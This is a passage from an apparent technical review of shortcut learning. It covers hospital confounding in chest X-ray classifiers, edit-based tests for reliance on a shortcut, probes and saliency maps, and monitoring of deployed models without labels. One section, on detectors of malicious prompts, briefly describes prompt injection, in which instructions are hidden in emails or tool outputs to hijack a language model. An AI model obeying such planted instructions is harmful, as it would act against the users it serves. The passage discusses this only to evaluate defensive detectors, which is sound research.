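| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those systems and 0.815 in Indiana. It did no worse in Indiana than within either training system, where its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The 0.931 is higher than all of these because it includes comparisons between patients from different systems, and ranking those correctly takes little more than identifying where each image came from.

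From the prevalence figures, we can calculate how well a rule would separate images with and without pneumonia if it used only the hospital system. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from the two systems, and NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. If we pick one image of each kind at random, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same system, and a tie counts as half, so the rule scores about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on their test images, ignoring the image contents, and obtained 0.861.

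The researchers trained a network to identify the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The metal tokens helped, but removing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% confidence.

The three systems also differ in their patients, machines and labelling, any of which could lower a score in Indiana. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. Overall pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the split of cases between the two systems varied.

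| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both systems | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When prevalence was equal in the two systems, the source of an image did not help predict the diagnosis, and the internal and external scores were nearly the same. Unequal prevalence raised the internal score in all four cohorts, and each increase was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the difference in prevalence inflated the internal score.

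The evidence that it also made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. All four external scores fell, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. In the natural data, the network with the most inflated internal score also had the highest score in Indiana. The small number of cases may also be why neither single-system network did significantly worse in Indiana than on patients from its own system, although both did significantly worse on patients from the other system.

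### Malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a test with more groups, using classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. Some of these prompts ask for harmful material directly. Others hide instructions in an email or a web tool's output to hijack a model that reads it. Fomin collected about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets and passed each through a language model. A linear classifier then predicted from the model's internal activations whether the prompt was malicious. Two datasets were nearly alike, so Fomin merged them and left each of the resulting 17 out of training in turn.

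With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, while leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Fomin also compared accuracy on the official test sets of six datasets, with and without the rest of each dataset in training. The difference ranged from about 1 to 25 percentage points.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified the right dataset 96.6% of the time. Single-label datasets don't explain the whole accuracy gap, because five datasets with both labels still had an average gap of 12.5 points.

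Some of the AUC gap may come from how the AUC was calculated. The leave-out AUC pools the outputs of 17 separately trained classifiers, and a score of 0.7 may mean different things from different classifiers. Pooling doesn't affect the drops in accuracy within single datasets.

To find features tied to one dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once, which are easier to interpret. The test compares each feature's weight in the full classifier, w_j, with its weight after retraining without dataset i:

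$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If r_j is near 1, the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If r_j is near zero, leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to almost nothing, and if r_j is negative, the weight changes sign. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut when r_j was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with Llama and 22 (44%) with a larger model, Gemma-3-27B. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

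Six of the 14 Llama features looked sound under a simpler check because they were active more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, but one of the six kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out. A low r_j does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a feature that correctly detects some kind of attack will also lose its weight if the missing dataset holds nearly all the examples of that attack.

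Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six with Llama and the last with Gemma.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalise information that identifies the dataset during training | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best separate datasets | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give prompts from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
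| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

In the activations, the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, although most of these methods assume the two can be separated. Removing the 16 dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on a collection of attacks through software tools. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the drop came from removing those particular directions.

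When Fomin removed the 14 suspicious features from the Llama classifier, AUC changed by only 0.1 point because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Gaps in the training data could be part of the cause. A left-out dataset may contain kinds of attack that the remaining datasets barely cover, and even a classifier that used no shortcuts would struggle with those. Two of the datasets consist of direct requests for harmful material. When Fomin left them out one at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts, but when both were left out, it caught 44.6%. The score for a left-out dataset therefore depends on whether a similar dataset stays in the training data.

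### Recognising the program instead of the fault

In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) went further in separating shortcuts from missing knowledge. The data were 5,542 training records from 38 neural network programs into which Jahan had inserted faults. A classifier had to identify the type of fault from measurements such as the loss in the first few rounds of training. With four types of fault, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each type) was 0.469 when runs of the same program could appear in both training and testing, but 0.279 on programs left out of training. Guessing would give 0.25.

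One control shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program. This destroys any link between a run's measurements and its fault, but keeps each program's usual mixture of faults. On a version of the task with six fault types, the classifier scored 0.41 with shuffled labels and 0.47 with the true ones, where guessing gives 0.17. It could get most of its score by recognising the program and naming a fault common in that program. A separate classifier identified the program from the measurements with 62% accuracy, where guessing gives under 3%.

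In another control, Jahan rescaled the measurements so that every program had the same average and spread. Accuracy fell from 0.468 to 0.325 on familiar programs, but only from 0.178 to 0.158 on unfamiliar ones, where both scores were close to chance. The rescaling therefore mostly removed information that helped only on familiar programs.

When a model is given extra measurements, the ordinary score could favour the wrong model for use on new programs. In a task of detecting when training and validation accuracy diverge, adding data on the optimiser and the network's activations raised AUC from 0.899 to 0.971 on familiar programs but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.782 on unfamiliar ones. The drop is uncertain, because the 95% interval around 0.782 runs from 0.434 to 0.988. Jahan calculated the intervals by resampling programs instead of individual runs, which is the right choice for a claim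 about new programs. The intervals are wide because the thousands of runs came from only 38 programs.

### How far external scores usually fall

Enough radiology algorithms have been tested externally to give some idea of how much performance usually drops. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse externally. If external data made no difference, only about half of the scores should have dropped by chance. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21. No characteristic of the studies was associated with the size of the drop, so developers can't use the review to predict how much their own algorithms' scores will drop.

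*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a later review of six studies of CT and MRI scans, found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03, though just four of the studies gave AUCs for both settings. The largest change was in a model that detects neck fractures. On an older group of patients, it found 86% of the fractures, compared with 85% before, but its specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. Suleman and colleagues rated this study as having a high risk of bias because of how it selected patients.

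Results in other fields are just as uneven. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists an MRI model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital. It also lists a model based on movement and handwriting whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of training.

Published external tests may not be typical, because researchers choose whether to run them. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies had run one, and suggests that groups with stronger methods are more inclined to try. Scores on small external datasets can also be too high or too low by chance. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an external score is higher than the internal one, since leakage or an unrepresentative dataset can produce that result. Zech and colleagues explain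 that it can also happen harmlessly, when a model trained on messy labels is tested on a set that doctors have carefully selected and labelled.

### When the new source shares the shortcut

An external score measures performance at one more source, so, like the original score, it can be correct there and still fail to predict performance at the next. Developers can also overfit to it by checking it repeatedly, as they can with held-out data. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns of this for test periods, and the warning applies equally to outside hospitals.

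A model can score well on external data and still rely on a shortcut. In the two-signal model, accuracy would again be 90% at a second hospital where the shortcut is still right 90% of the time. Zech and colleagues describe how this could happen with pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so many X-rays of the condition show one, and a network may learn to detect the tube. Since doctors elsewhere use chest tubes too, the network could also score well on archived X-rays from another hospital. But new patients in an emergency department have no tube yet, and the network might clear those who need treatment. DeGrave and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about external tests of COVID-19 X-ray models. Benchmarks also fail to reveal a shortcut if it still works in their shifted data.

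In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well external tests detect known shortcuts. They studied ten language models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that models answer by picking out words from a passage. One known shortcut is to choose an answer near words from the question. For each of five such shortcuts, the researchers divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it could not. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in its accuracy from the first group to the second.

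They then ranked the models by reliance and by accuracy on other datasets, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none. To see whether the datasets contained the same shortcuts, they also trained a model on each dataset and measured each model's reliance in the same way.

| Dataset | Agreement between accuracy and low reliance (τ) | Average reliance after training on this dataset |
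|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (the ordinary validation score) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Three external datasets ranked the models slightly better than the validation score did. Ten models form only 45 pairs, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.70 is two or three pairs and could easily be chance. The low figures are harder to dismiss as chance. The NaturalQuestions ranking matched the reliance ranking on little more than half the pairs, and a developer picking the most robust model would have done better using the validation score. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions have unusual formatting and therefore measured how well models cope with the format.

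The last column suggests why an external dataset can miss a shortcut. Models trained on the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, in two cases about five times as much as the SQuAD model did, so the same shortcuts can raise scores on both SQuAD and the external dataset. But sharing shortcuts didn't always make a dataset a bad test. TriviaQA produced one of the most reliant models but gave the best ranking, and the researchers could not find a property that explained both results. Their comparison also covers only the five shortcuts that earlier work had identified and that most of the models used, so a dataset that ranks models well on those may still miss a shortcut that nobody has described.

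## Altering the suspected shortcut and keeping the rest fixed

If an external dataset shares a shortcut with the training data, a good score on it reveals little about what the model uses. Developers can instead test the model directly by changing a suspected shortcut in a set of inputs, while keeping the intended signal fixed, and measuring how much the outputs change. Each altered input is compared with its original, so the test needs no second data source and often no labels.

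### The edit and its control

Let g(x) be the model's score for an input x, such as its log odds of pneumonia. Let x′ be a copy of x with the shortcut changed, and x″ a copy with a control edit, which changes something else by a similar amount. There is evidence of reliance if, on average over many inputs,

$$|g(x')-g(x)|\quad\text{clearly exceeds}\quad|g(x'')-g(x)|.$$

The control is necessary because almost any edit can change a neural network's output. Pasting a different metal token into an X-ray also creates new edges and covers whatever was underneath. The output might have changed just as much if the patch had come from an empty corner of another scan.

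In the two-signal model, an edit can change one signal without affecting the other. When both signals point to pneumonia, the trained model gives it a probability of 97%. Changing only the shortcut lowers this to 28% and reverses the answer, while changing only the intended signal lowers it to 72%, which is not enough to reverse the answer. Counting only reversed answers would therefore miss the model's use of the intended signal, so it is better to measure the change in probability.

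The test measures how much the model relies on the shortcut, and none of these figures depends on ρ_live. They would be the same whether the shortcut stayed right in 90% of live cases or only 35%, so they can't show whether it will keep working in live use.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. The 408 positive images came from a public collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled largely from figures in scientific papers. The negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. The source of an image therefore determined its label completely, whereas in the pneumonia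 data of Zech and colleagues the hospital was only a strong clue. Any consistent difference between the two collections would predict the COVID-19 label perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images and badly on the other dataset, although the Spanish data had seemed safer for training because its positive and negative images came from one region. The negative images all came from one hospital, while the positive ones came from several and from a different period.

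A fall like this could have causes other than a shortcut, so the researchers tested other explanations. They tried simpler models, which might have been less prone to learning shortcuts, but the scores fell just as much. The meaning of the label might also have changed, since images chosen for publication probably show clearer signs of disease than images from everyone with a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

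To find features to edit, they used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The team also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders.

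They then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive image and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. For the positive image, no random patch had as large an effect. For the negative image, the reported p-value of 0.005 means that four did. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative image to its top corners, where they usually appeared in positive images. This raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had as large an effect.

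These effects are very large, and the controls make it hard to attribute them to the pasting itself. But each figure comes from one image or one pair, so the results show that a marker can strongly affect the network's output, but not how often it determines the answer.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts keep working at new hospitals. The difference in patients' positions, for example, was present in both datasets. Networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays (front to back or back to front) almost as well in the other dataset as in their own. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, it can raise the external score too. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is a reasonable inference because the score had already halved, but they did not measure how much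 of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

### Existing cases where the shortcut is wrong

Testing on existing cases where the shortcut points to the wrong label is easier than making realistic edits. In the two-signal example, the shortcut is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 held-out cases. A model that follows it gets all 1,000 wrong and the other 9,000 right, while a model that follows the intended signal gets 77.5% right in both groups. The first model has the higher overall score, 90% against 77.5%, but scoring the two groups separately shows its reliance on the shortcut. Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance this way by comparing scores on questions that a shortcut could solve with scores on questions that it could not.

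*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* applies the idea to collapsed lungs, where the suspected shortcut is the chest tube used in treatment. A widely used X-ray classifier did poorly on patients without a tube, regardless of the size of the collapse, and notably better when the test set contained more patients with tubes. But treated patients may differ from new ones in other ways, and comparing groups of patients cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the tube.

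Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use such cases as a screen and edits as the main test. Their method looks for surface patterns in text that predict a label. In MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, the word "never" goes with contradiction (an odds ratio of 2.86). A language model proposes patterns in the form of short programs that return true or false, and a pattern must predict the label in two separate parts of the data. For a pattern b linked to label k, the screen then compares two rates:

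$$r_{\text{present}}=P(\hat y=k\mid b=1,\ y\neq k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{absent}},$$

where ŷ is the classifier's answer, y is the true label, and r_absent is the corresponding rate for texts without the pattern. If the classifier relies on "never", it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when the word is there.

For each pattern that passes, a language model rewrites the texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as used if removing it significantly lowers the probability that the classifier gives the linked label. Of ten patterns in MNLI, the classifier BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a later model trained on the same examples, used six. BERT used patterns linked to contradiction that RoBERTa did not. When judging whether reviews were positive, the models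 used none of the patterns that the method had found in the data. A search for correlations in the training data would have flagged the same patterns for every model, whether or not the model used them.

The criterion does not require a control rewrite that leaves the pattern in place, so part of a small shift could come from the rewriting itself.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

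Researchers also look for shortcuts and intended signals inside a network. They often use a linear probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may not use it.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. They studied networks that predict how physical systems move. The probe gives a direction u in the activations that corresponds to a quantity such as energy. They then take the activations h for one state of the system and replace only the part along u with its value from a second state, the donor:

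$$h_{\text{new}}=h+u\left(\langle u,h_{\text{donor}}\rangle-\langle u,h\rangle\right).$$

If the network uses energy, its output should change in line with the donor's energy. As a control, the replacement is repeated along a random direction. For a network that predicts the next position of a pendulum, the probe recovered energy perfectly (R² = 1.00), but the correlation between the change in output and the change in energy was −0.01. The effect was smaller than with the random direction. The network could predict the next position from the current position and speed without using energy.

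They then compared twelve models on a task with a shortcut. A probe recovered the intended quantity perfectly from all twelve, so anyone relying on probes would have approved every model. On data where the shortcut no longer worked, six models failed, with an accuracy of 14%, and the other six reached 100%. The replacement test separated the two groups. Its score compares how strongly the quantity affects an output that depends on it with how strongly it affects the model's ordinary prediction. The score was about −0.13 for the models that failed and 0.66 for those that did not.

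Across the twelve models, this score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the new data. Most of that correlation comes from the wide gap between two tight groups of models, so the experiment is better evidence that the test can distinguish very different models than that it can rank similar ones. The experiment also used only one artificial task. A negative result doesn't prove that a model ignores the shortcut, because networks often store the same quantity along several directions, and replacing one copy leaves the others in place.

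Saliency maps have a similar limitation, although they are useful for suggesting what to edit. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a coloured square that researchers had added to pictures of animals, and four kinds of map correctly placed almost all the importance inside the square. A map was less helpful in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), where a network had learned to rely on an added patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The map for one of these mistakes highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the patch, because the patch was not in the picture. Adding the patch and running the network again would have directly tested whether the network relied on it.

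*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that maps may not show a shortcut in every image, even when the network uses it consistently. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes a study of watermarked pictures, concludes that such explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. A map can therefore also highlight a bright marker that has little influence on the answer.

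### Edits that go wrong

The test assumes that the edit changes the shortcut and leaves the intended signal alone. Researchers can occasionally guarantee this. When Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values in their mathematical problems, they reran both search algorithms on all 240 test problems and confirmed that the right answers had not changed. The fall in their model's score was therefore clear evidence of a shortcut. For algorithms that use the values as well as their order, stretching also changed the right answers, so a fall in the score could not show whether the model had relied on a shortcut.

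Edits to medical images come with no such guarantee. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained a generator that can redraw a patient's X-ray as if the machine had taken it from the other side, and used its images to detect a shortcut in a classifier. They checked the edits with separate classifiers, which recognised the new view in 99.6% of the images. The patient's sex still matched in 94.8%, but the presence or absence of fluid around the lungs matched the original record in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches are probably the checking classifier's own errors, since it would also misread some unedited images. Still, a test for reliance on the view would be hard to interpret if the edit also added or removed signs of disease. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals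 using Causal Explanations*, object to generated edits in general because they explain one black box with another, so a surprising result could come from either the classifier or the generator.

Developers often use another AI model to check edits and reject bad ones. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) examines what happens when this checker makes mistakes. In one experiment, a network that was supposed to find shortcuts learned to paint over the object itself, and the checker accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. A classifier that changes its answer after such an edit is behaving correctly, but the test would count the change as reliance on a shortcut.

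Edits from a text-guided image editor had the opposite fault. They damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background. If the failed edits have no effect on the output, a test in which 14% of the edits succeed will understate the background's effect about sevenfold.

People can check a random sample of the accepted edits and allow for the errors they find. If the answer changes in a fraction Γ of accepted edits, and at most a fraction δ of those edits are bad, then

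$$\text{fraction of good edits that change the answer}\le\frac{\Gamma}{1-\delta}.$$

Even if all 50 checked edits are good, δ could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. That would turn a Γ of 10% into a limit of 10.6%, without allowing for sampling error in Γ. The correction accounts for edits that damaged the object, but edits that left the background unchanged need a separate check.

Alavi's results also suggest that a control should use the same kind of operation as the edit being tested, not just match its size. With simple pixel changes as the control, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. It flagged none when the control was the same kind of operation. Alavi introduced this control after seeing the problem, so it needs confirmation on new data, but the reasoning is sound because replacing a whole background disturbs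 an image more than adjusting its colours. The random patches in the COVID-19 study meet this standard, since the researchers cut and pasted them in the same way as the markers.

### Shortcuts that nobody tested

An edit can only test a shortcut that somebody has thought of. Researchers had already tested models trained on ImageNet, the most popular benchmark in computer vision, for reliance on backgrounds and textures. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) then identified another shortcut, a watermark in Chinese characters that apparently gave the names of box factories or their staff. It appeared on many of the pictures of cardboard boxes in the training set but on none of those in the validation set.

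The team added a similar watermark to every validation picture. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models they tested, and by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of its lost accuracy probably has a cause other than the shortcut, such as the watermark covering the object. The pictures of cartons are better evidence of the shortcut, because ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose by 40 points when the watermark was added, even though it hid part of the carton. Accuracy on these pictures also rose, by 12 to 16 points, for models trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web.

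Testing several known shortcuts one at a time can also mislead. The same team built a dataset of city and country cars in which both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, matched the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points on pictures with the wrong background and by 11.2 points on pictures with the wrong object. With both wrong, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the two separate drops combined.

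Changing shortcuts one at a time and counting reversed answers can miss a model's reliance on them, because two shortcuts can together outweigh the intended signal even when neither could alone. Suppose the intended signal adds 1.5 to the score for the right answer, and two shortcuts add 1 each. If one shortcut reverses, the total falls from 3.5 to 1.5 and the answer is still right. If both reverse, it falls to −0.5 and the answer is wrong. In an experiment by Alavi with eight shortcuts, this method found no reliance in three of five training runs. Measuring the change in score instead found all eight.

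Correcting a model for one shortcut can make it rely more on another. When developers corrected the car classifier using background labels, one standard method cut the loss from a wrong background to 4.2 points but raised the loss from a wrong object to 26.9. They would have to repeat every edit test after the correction, and the tests would still miss any shortcut not on their list. Alavi's theory gives a guarantee only for the kinds of change that the edits make.

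### The same reliance in two datasets

In a rare case, researchers studying detectors of fake speech made the same edits to a dataset where the shortcut worked and to one where it had weakened. In the first, a standard dataset from 2019, silences at the start and end of a recording help distinguish real speech from computer-generated speech. The organisers of the 2021 version cut many of these silences from the real recordings and also passed the audio through telephone and internet connections.

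Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, added four seconds of silence to the start of recordings. This leaves the speech unchanged, including any traces of how a computer produced it. They measured a weighted cost of errors, where 0 is perfect. The table shows costs calculated from the paper's relative changes for two detectors trained on the 2019 data. One had standard training, and the other was also trained on recordings with the silences trimmed off.

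| Detector | Test data | Cost before editing | Silence added to fakes only | Silence added to all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2019 | 0.004 | about 0.26 | about 0.26 |
| Standard | 2021 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Trimmed silences | 2019 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed silences | 2021 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The 2019 results make it unlikely that the standard detector failed simply because the input was unfamiliar, even though four seconds is much longer than the silences in the training data. The added silence made fakes pass as real. If unfamiliarity were the problem, adding silence to real recordings should have produced further errors by making real speech look fake, but the cost stayed at about 0.26.

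The effect of removing the lowest frequencies from all recordings was harder to interpret. Every detector performed worse, including those trained with trimmed silences. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of genuine traces of speech synthesis, the signal the detectors were meant to use.

They report that silence raised the standard detector's cost by more than 60 times its original value on the 2019 data but by only about 60% on the 2021 data, and link the difference to the weaker shortcut in the 2021 data. But most of that difference arises because the original cost on the 2019 data was very small. In absolute terms, adding silence to fakes raised the cost by about 0.25 in 2019 and 0.17 in 2021. The absolute increases also qualify their conclusion that trimming made detectors fully independent of silence, since the cost for the detector in the table still rose by 0.10 and 0.13.

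Both tests used the same standard detector, and it responded to silence to a broadly similar degree in each. Before any editing, though, its detection cost was about 75 times higher on the 2021 data. The telephone connections account for some of that increase, but the shortened silences had also removed a cue the detector still relied on.

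## Watching a deployed model without labels

Researchers could measure the rise in fake-speech detectors' errors because the 2021 recordings were labeled. After release, a model's inputs usually arrive well before their labels. For example, it can take 14 days to find out whether a prediction that a patient will die within 14 days was right. In the meantime, developers can watch the model's inputs and outputs. A change in either may mean that accuracy has fallen, but that conclusion always requires an assumption about the missing labels.

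### Checking the inputs

The simplest monitor compares how often each feature occurs in recent cases with how often it occurs in held-out data. This would have detected the change at the hospital that bought mobile X-ray machines for its wards, where scans marked "portable" rose from 1,000 to 4,500 a month. But the monitor misses changes in a feature's relation to the label when the feature stays equally common. For example, the new admissions policy in intensive care roughly halved the chance that a patient with a marked scan had pneumonia, but could have left the number of marked scans unchanged. Testing every feature separately also produces false alarms, an average of 45 when nothing has changed if there are 900 features and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate.

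Single-feature checks fail in the two-signal example too. Suppose ρ, the shortcut's correlation with the label, moves from 0.80 in training to −0.30 in live use, while the intended signal's correlation γ stays at 0.55. The two labels are equally common, so each signal is still +1 in half of all cases. But the signals disagree more often, because

$$\Pr(Z\neq S)=\frac{1-\gamma\rho}{2},$$

which rises from 28% to 58.25%. A check on both signals together would notice this quickly. If developers raise an alarm whenever the signals disagree in at least 20 of 50 live cases, they will get a false alarm about 5% of the time and catch this change more than 99% of the time.

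Real inputs have too many features for anyone to check every combination. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes a common solution, training a classifier to tell older cases from recent ones. If it does better than chance, the inputs have changed. In the example, with equal numbers of old and new cases, a classifier that uses both signals could be right 65% of the time, while one that uses only one signal could do no better than 50%.

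A joint test of this kind would miss the case where every label flips, because it relies on accuracy staying the same unless the inputs change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) tried a milder version by corrupting labels in one direction without changing the inputs, and its monitors detected the change in none of five time windows. In a similar test, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found exactly zero change in every measure, including disagreement between models. These results follow from the set-up, because the monitors received the same data whether or not the labels changed. They don't show how often labels change in practice while the inputs stay the same.

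### Checking the model's outputs

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer. The average of these probabilities, the model's average confidence, equals its accuracy if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right in 80% of the cases where it gives its answer an 80% probability, and so on. In the two-signal example, the model's confidence (97% when the signals agree, 72% when they don't) averages 90% on held-out data, which is exactly its accuracy. In live use, the average is

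$$0.4175\times 0.969+0.5825\times 0.723=0.826.$$

Average confidence therefore falls by about 7 points, but accuracy falls by 55 points, to 35%. The model learned its confidence from the training source and is no longer calibrated. It is now right 65% of the time when the signals agree and 14% of the time when they disagree.

Developers can also monitor feature attributions, which divide each output among the features that contributed to it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares attributions on new data with those on training data and calls a difference between them "explanation shift". One advantage over testing the inputs is that a change in a feature the model ignores doesn't raise an alarm, because that feature's attribution is zero. The method assumes that when the model becomes less accurate, its attributions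 also change.

In the two-signal model, the attributions are 1.24 × Z and 2.20 × S. Each has the same distribution before and after the shift, so again only a joint check detects the shift. The share of cases in which the two attributions have the same sign falls from 72% to about 42%. Mougan Navarro accepts that a change in the relation between inputs and labels alone does not change the model's behaviour, and that detecting it requires labels.

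Another approach is to measure how often two models disagree. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which developers train the same kind of model twice with different random choices, then use the share of live cases on which the two copies disagree as an estimate of the error rate. The estimate is accurate only if the models are calibrated on the live data. In the two-signal example, both copies would output S every time and never disagree, so the estimated error rate would be zero, while the true rate is 10% on held-out data and 65% after the shift. A second model is much more useful if it relies on a different signal. A model that followed the intended signal would disagree with the shortcut model in 58.25% of live cases, but the disagreement would not show which model was right.

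### The same inputs with different accuracies

The joint distribution of the two signals is

$$\Pr(Z=z,\,S=s)=\frac{1+zs\,\gamma\rho}{4}.$$

The rate at which the two signals disagree depends on γ and ρ only through their product, which is 0.55 × (−0.30) = −0.165 after the shift. The product would be the same if the shortcut were intact (ρ = 0.80) and the intended signal had broken (γ = −0.206). Either way, the signals disagree in 58.25% of cases, and every other statistic of the unlabelled data is the same too. The table includes a third possibility, in which the signals' errors are no longer independent.

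| What happened | Intended signal right | Shortcut right (the model's accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut reversed and the intended signal is intact | 77.5% | 35% |
| The intended signal broke and the shortcut is intact | 39.7% | 90% |
| Each combination of signals still predicts the label as it did in training | 56.6% | 82.6% |

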